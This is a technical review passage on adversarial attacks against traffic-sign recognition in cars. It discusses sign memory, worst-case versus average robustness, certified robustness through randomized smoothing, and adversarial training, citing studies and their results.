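One recognition can be enough for an attack to work because some cars store the signs they read. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial. Their software stored the sign and its location, and cleared them only once the car passed that location.

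For such a car, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach. An "appearing attack", which makes the software detect a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the software to store a sign. If *f*<sub>j</sub> is the attack's success rate in stretch *j*, the chance of success over the whole approach is

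$$S_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j,\qquad S_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If an approach has five independent stretches and the success rate is 50% in each, a hiding attack that must work in all five succeeds in 3% of approaches, while an appearing attack that needs to work in only one succeeds in 97%. Averaged over frames, both would score 50%.

For the printed stop signs in the distance table, this calculation lowers the success rate of Eykholt's attack from 56.8% to 6.6%, Zhao's from 87.1% to 45.1% and Jia's from 47.5% to 5.2%. These are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

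The formulas assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, which is doubtful. In the car tests, each attack worked in either all three runs or none. In the test by Morgulis and colleagues, the signs that fooled the car did so on almost every lap. If a pattern tends to work throughout an approach or not at all, multiplying the rates understates how well hiding attacks work.

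A car's memory for signs can't fully explain why attacks failed. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, and both successful attacks were against a car that did store them. The scoring rule may also have made attacks on the car without memory more likely to fail, because an attack on a stop sign apparently counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any point before passing it.

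Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that replace one sign's label with another's, as GRAPHITE and most of the attacks in *DARTS* do. They point out that the outcome of such an attack would depend on what the car does when it reads two different labels during one approach. If it keeps the first label, the most distant readings decide the result. If a new label replaces the old one, a speed-limit attack has to work in the last few metres. A pattern that works only in the far half of the approach and one that works only in the near half both score 50% when averaged over frames, but only the far-half pattern would fool a car that keeps the first label.

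## Average, worst-case and guaranteed robustness

A transform-robustness score gives only an average. For the same ranges of angle, light and blur, a tester can also search for a setting that makes the classifier fail, or try to prove that none exists.

Suppose a classifier reads an unaltered stop sign correctly at every angle from −50° to 50°, except between 31.2° and 31.8°. Its average accuracy over the range is 99.4%, and a test at 100 random angles has a 55% chance of finding no error. A test at every whole degree would miss the failure. A search in steps of a tenth of a degree would find it, but could miss a narrower band elsewhere. Only a proof that also covers the angles between the tested ones can rule out such bands.

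Such a narrow failure matters most when the slant of the sign stays the same as the car approaches. A sign that a lorry has twisted by 31.5° looks equally slanted to a forward-facing camera in every frame, so the car would misread it throughout the approach. If the slant changes along the way, the failure may affect one frame or none.

The two measures can also give different results for the same attacks. Feng and colleagues' single-view attacks succeeded in only a fifth of test views on average, but 92% of the attacks succeeded in at least one view.

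### Searching for the worst rotation and shift

A worst-case search can use rotations and shifts alone, without an added pattern. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated ordinary pictures in their own plane by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They tested all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted a picture as correct only if the network labelled every version correctly. A second search, "worst-of-10", needs less computation: it draws ten random versions and keeps the one on which the network does worst. A third followed the gradient of the network's error with respect to the angle and the shifts for 200 steps.

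The table gives the accuracy of standard networks of the time on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on the photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random version | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random versions | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 versions | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

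A random rotation and shift lowered the network's accuracy on the digit images by only five points, but for about three quarters of the images, the network misclassified at least one version. The failures cluster on certain images. If every random version had the same 5.8% chance of failing, independently of the others, only 55% of the images would have been classified correctly in all ten draws, but 73% were.

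Engstrom's team repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame, to check whether lost edges explained the low accuracy. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and fell to 15.4% on ImageNet.

The gradient search did badly because the network's error has many low peaks as the angle changes, and following the gradient leads only to a nearby one. The angles that fool a network often form separate bands, as in the stop-sign example. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) confirmed in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* that searching the full grid finds the most damaging versions.

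A full grid is practical for three parameters but not for many more. The simulation in *GRAPHITE* draws six parameters. With 31 angles, five crop sizes, 25 crop positions, 11 gamma values and four blur kernels, a full grid would need 170,500 views per sign, more than the 126,000 queries the attack uses on average. A worst-of-*k* search is the realistic choice there, although it can only show that a failure exists, not rule one out.

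### What a certificate says

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's label for one picture stays the same at every setting in a given range, including settings that nobody tested. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. No choice of settings within the range can push accuracy below that figure.

Randomized smoothing is one way to get a certificate. It replaces the network's single answer with a vote. A program makes many copies of the picture, applies a random transformation to each, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. The certificate applies to the result of the vote, not to the network on its own.

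Gamma changes suit this method because two in a row are equivalent to one: (*x*^γ)^β = *x*^(γβ). If someone has already darkened the picture with an exponent γ, the program votes on copies with exponents γβ instead of β. The copies are of the same kind but in different proportions, which limits how far the result of the vote can shift.

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, work out how far. They draw β from a Rayleigh distribution, which is skewed and single-peaked over the positive numbers, and scale it to have a median of 1. The probability that β is below *z* is then 1 − 2^(−*z*²).

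Suppose the network gives the right label for a share *p* of the draws. For a darkening, the worst arrangement puts all its errors at the largest exponents, above some limit *z*, so that *p* = 1 − 2^(−*z*²). After the darkening, the network is right whenever γβ is below *z*, which means whenever β is below *z*/γ. The right label keeps its majority as long as more than half of the draws fall below *z*/γ, and they do if *z*/γ is above 1. Every darkening with γ below *z* is therefore safe. The same argument for brightening, with all the errors at the smallest exponents, gives the lower limit:

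$$\sqrt{\log_2\frac{1}{p}}<\gamma<\sqrt{\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}} .$$

| Share of draws with the right label | Certified range of γ |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.57 to 1.52 |
| 90% | 0.39 to 1.82 |
| 99% | 0.12 to 2.58 |
| 99.9% | 0.04 to 3.16 |

The darkest setting in *GRAPHITE*, γ = 3.5, needs 99.98%, so even 99.9% is not enough. The program can only estimate *p* by sampling. To keep the risk of a false certificate to one in 1,000, it would need about 34,000 draws without an error for each picture.

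The share of votes required to certify the whole range from 1/3.5 to 3.5 falls to 89.5% if the natural logarithm of β follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. But 21% of the draws then lie outside that range, and to reach 89.5% the network has to classify at least half of those very dark or very pale images correctly.

The guarantee also depends on exact arithmetic. Saving an image with 256 levels per colour rounds its pixel values after the first gamma change, so two changes in a row no longer equal a single combined change. Muravev and Petiushko found that this error was usually too big to ignore. They repaired the proof by making the network robust to small pixel noise as well, which significantly reduced accuracy. Gamma changes are also a poor model of changes in light, so a certificate for γ does not guarantee robustness to clouds or sunset.

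### Blur, rotation and the problem of interpolation

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended smoothing to many transformations. Gaussian blur behaves much like gamma, except that the parameters add instead of multiplying. Blurring with variance σ₁² and then σ₂² equals one blur with variance σ₁² + σ₂², so a vote over random amounts of blur gives a certificate. This addition rule holds for the full bell curve but not for truncated kernels. For example, two passes with a 3×3 kernel cover an area five pixels wide. Testing all four of *GRAPHITE*'s kernel sizes gives a simpler guarantee at any fixed setting of the other parameters.

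The argument fails for rotation because rotating a picture twice by 15° does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by 30°. The program interpolates each time, which mixes neighbouring pixels. A vote over random rotations of an already rotated picture therefore uses pictures that the original vote did not include.

Li and colleagues get round this by certifying pixels instead of angles. They rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles α₁, …, α<sub>N</sub> and, at each one, hold a vote over copies with random pixel noise. That vote certifies a radius *R*, meaning that no change to the pixels smaller than *R* can alter the label. (They measure a change as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.) They then calculate an upper limit on how far the picture at any angle in the range can be from the nearest tested one. With φ(*x*, α) for the picture *x* rotated by α, the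 certificate holds if

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \min_{i}\ \lVert\varphi(x,\alpha)-\varphi(x,\alpha_i)\rVert_2<R ,$$

where *R* is the smallest radius found at any tested angle. The hard part is the left side, because it covers infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues bound it with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the pixels can change as the angle changes, which they compute from the contrast between neighbouring pixels and their distance from the centre. A proof of this kind would rule out the hidden band in the stop-sign example.

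The table compares the accuracy that Li and colleagues certified with the accuracy of ordinary networks under the strongest attacks they tried on the same ranges. Each figure comes from 500 test pictures.

| Range | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, ordinary network attacked | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, ordinary network attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ up to 4 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 6 (ImageNet) | 63.6% | 3.4% | 51.6% | 8.2% |
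| Brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 42.6% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 9.6% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| In-plane rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 21.4% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 51.2% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

The results for blur and brightness are impressive. A σ of 4 pixels on a 32-pixel picture is nearly three times the strongest blur that *GRAPHITE* probably uses, and *GRAPHITE*'s pictures are larger. For scaling on ImageNet, though, the guarantee greatly reduced accuracy. Under the same attacks, the certified system labelled 36.4% of the pictures correctly, against 49.8% for the ordinary network, because it had to work on noisy copies, which are harder to read.

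None of these certificates covers a sticker. Li and colleagues certify combinations of rotation, brightness and an arbitrary change to the pixels, but they limit the size of that change to 0.05. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 13 of its 255 steps is enough to reach that limit.

The rotations are also in-plane, so they don't represent a sign seen from the side. Research since *TSS* (2020) has moved closer to the road-sign case. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks against rotation, scaling, shearing and translation without a vote. Methods of this type calculate limits on every pixel over a range of settings and carry those limits through the network's layers. If the right label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest, the network is proven to choose the right label throughout that range. The team, from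 Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, reports tighter results and faster computation than earlier tools. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses changes of camera viewpoint, using Lipschitz constants to find linear limits on the pixels. Earlier work had linked geometric settings to pixel limits only for two-dimensional transformations. Road-sign studies use homographies to model viewing angle, so this method could in principle certify a clean stop sign over a range of angles.

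### Training against transformations

Taking a vote makes it possible to prove that a classifier is robust, but adds little robustness in practice. Muravev and Petiushko found that their smoothed classifier withstood gamma changes about as well as the same network without the vote, as long as the network had been trained with random gamma changes, so most of the practical benefit came from the training.

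Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data helps more on some datasets than on others. When Engstrom and colleagues did this, accuracy on the worst of the 775 versions of each image rose from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random versions raised the ImageNet figure to 53%, but took about six times as long as standard training.

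Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021), in *Beyond Lp Norms*, ran a similar test with 24 transformations, including perspective, gamma, several kinds of blur, snow and fog. They scored each picture on the worst of 50 random settings. Training that applied one randomly chosen transformation to each picture raised average accuracy over the 24 tests from 21.4% to 50.0% on ImageNet, and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 68.4% to 71.8%. The starting network had trained without any random changes, even the usual crops, which makes the gain look larger. They also found that training on one random version per picture worked about as well as training on the worst of ten. That contradicts the 20-point gap the earlier study found on ImageNet, but this comparison used an easier subset with ten classes.

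The benefit hardly carried over from one kind of change to another. On ImageNet, training against one geometric change improved accuracy on the other geometric changes by 10 points on average, but lowered it by 2 points on changes of brightness and contrast. Training against blur lowered accuracy on brightness and contrast changes by 6 points. A network that copes well with viewing angles may therefore be weak in poor light. The 50.0% figure also averages 24 separate tests, so it doesn't show how the network handles a picture that is slanted, dark and blurred at once.

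Robustness to changes in view does not imply robustness to adversarial pixel changes, or vice versa. On the ten-class subset, a network trained on the physical transformations alone got every picture wrong when Sehwag and colleagues let an attack change each pixel value by up to 2 out of 255. Engstrom's MNIST network trained against small pixel changes scored 1.2% on the worst rotation and shift, compared with 26% for the standard network.

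For attacks on road signs, the training data needs adversarial patterns as well. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their classifier with equal weight on normal signs and signs altered by a fast one-step method. In simulated views, the success rate of their attack on traffic signs fell from 36.7% to 2.5%, while the classifier still labelled 96.4% of normal validation images correctly. Attacks using altered logos succeeded more often, at 7.4%, probably because the training had included only traffic signs.

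The training examples had no random changes of view. A robust example took about 60 seconds to compute, so making one for each of the 86,000 training images would have taken 60 days on one processor. Training on the quicker examples worked encouragingly well, but this was a digital test of one network. The attack's perturbations were about as large as those used on the undefended network, so larger ones might have succeeded. One-step training can also leave a network with misleading gradients, which would stop the attack's search without removing the weakness. A hard-label attack such as GRAPHITE, which doesn't use gradients, would be a good way to check for this.

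*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) describes a way to train a sign classifier without adversarial examples. A model that handles both pictures and text writes a short description of each kind of sign, such as a red octagon for "stop". During training, an extra penalty pulls the network's internal features for a picture towards the description of the right sign, and a second penalty uses the similarity between the signs' names. The text is discarded after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

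On GTSRB, four networks' accuracy on signs attacked with Eykholt's sticker method started between 50% and 67% and rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. Accuracy under adversarial shadows rose by 3 to 12.5 points. On clean signs, all four networks ended at 99.99%, although two had started at 96%. Such a uniform result needs independent confirmation.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also put printed patches on a real "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Correct readings rose from 6 out of 16 to 12 out of 16. The 16 readings come from running four networks on the photographs from each distance, so they are not 16 independent trials. They cover one sign and one patch design, at distances a car reaches only just before passing the sign.

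The patterns in these tests were also made to fool networks other than the defended ones. An attacker with access to a defended network could compute a new pattern against it, but the team leaves that test to future work.
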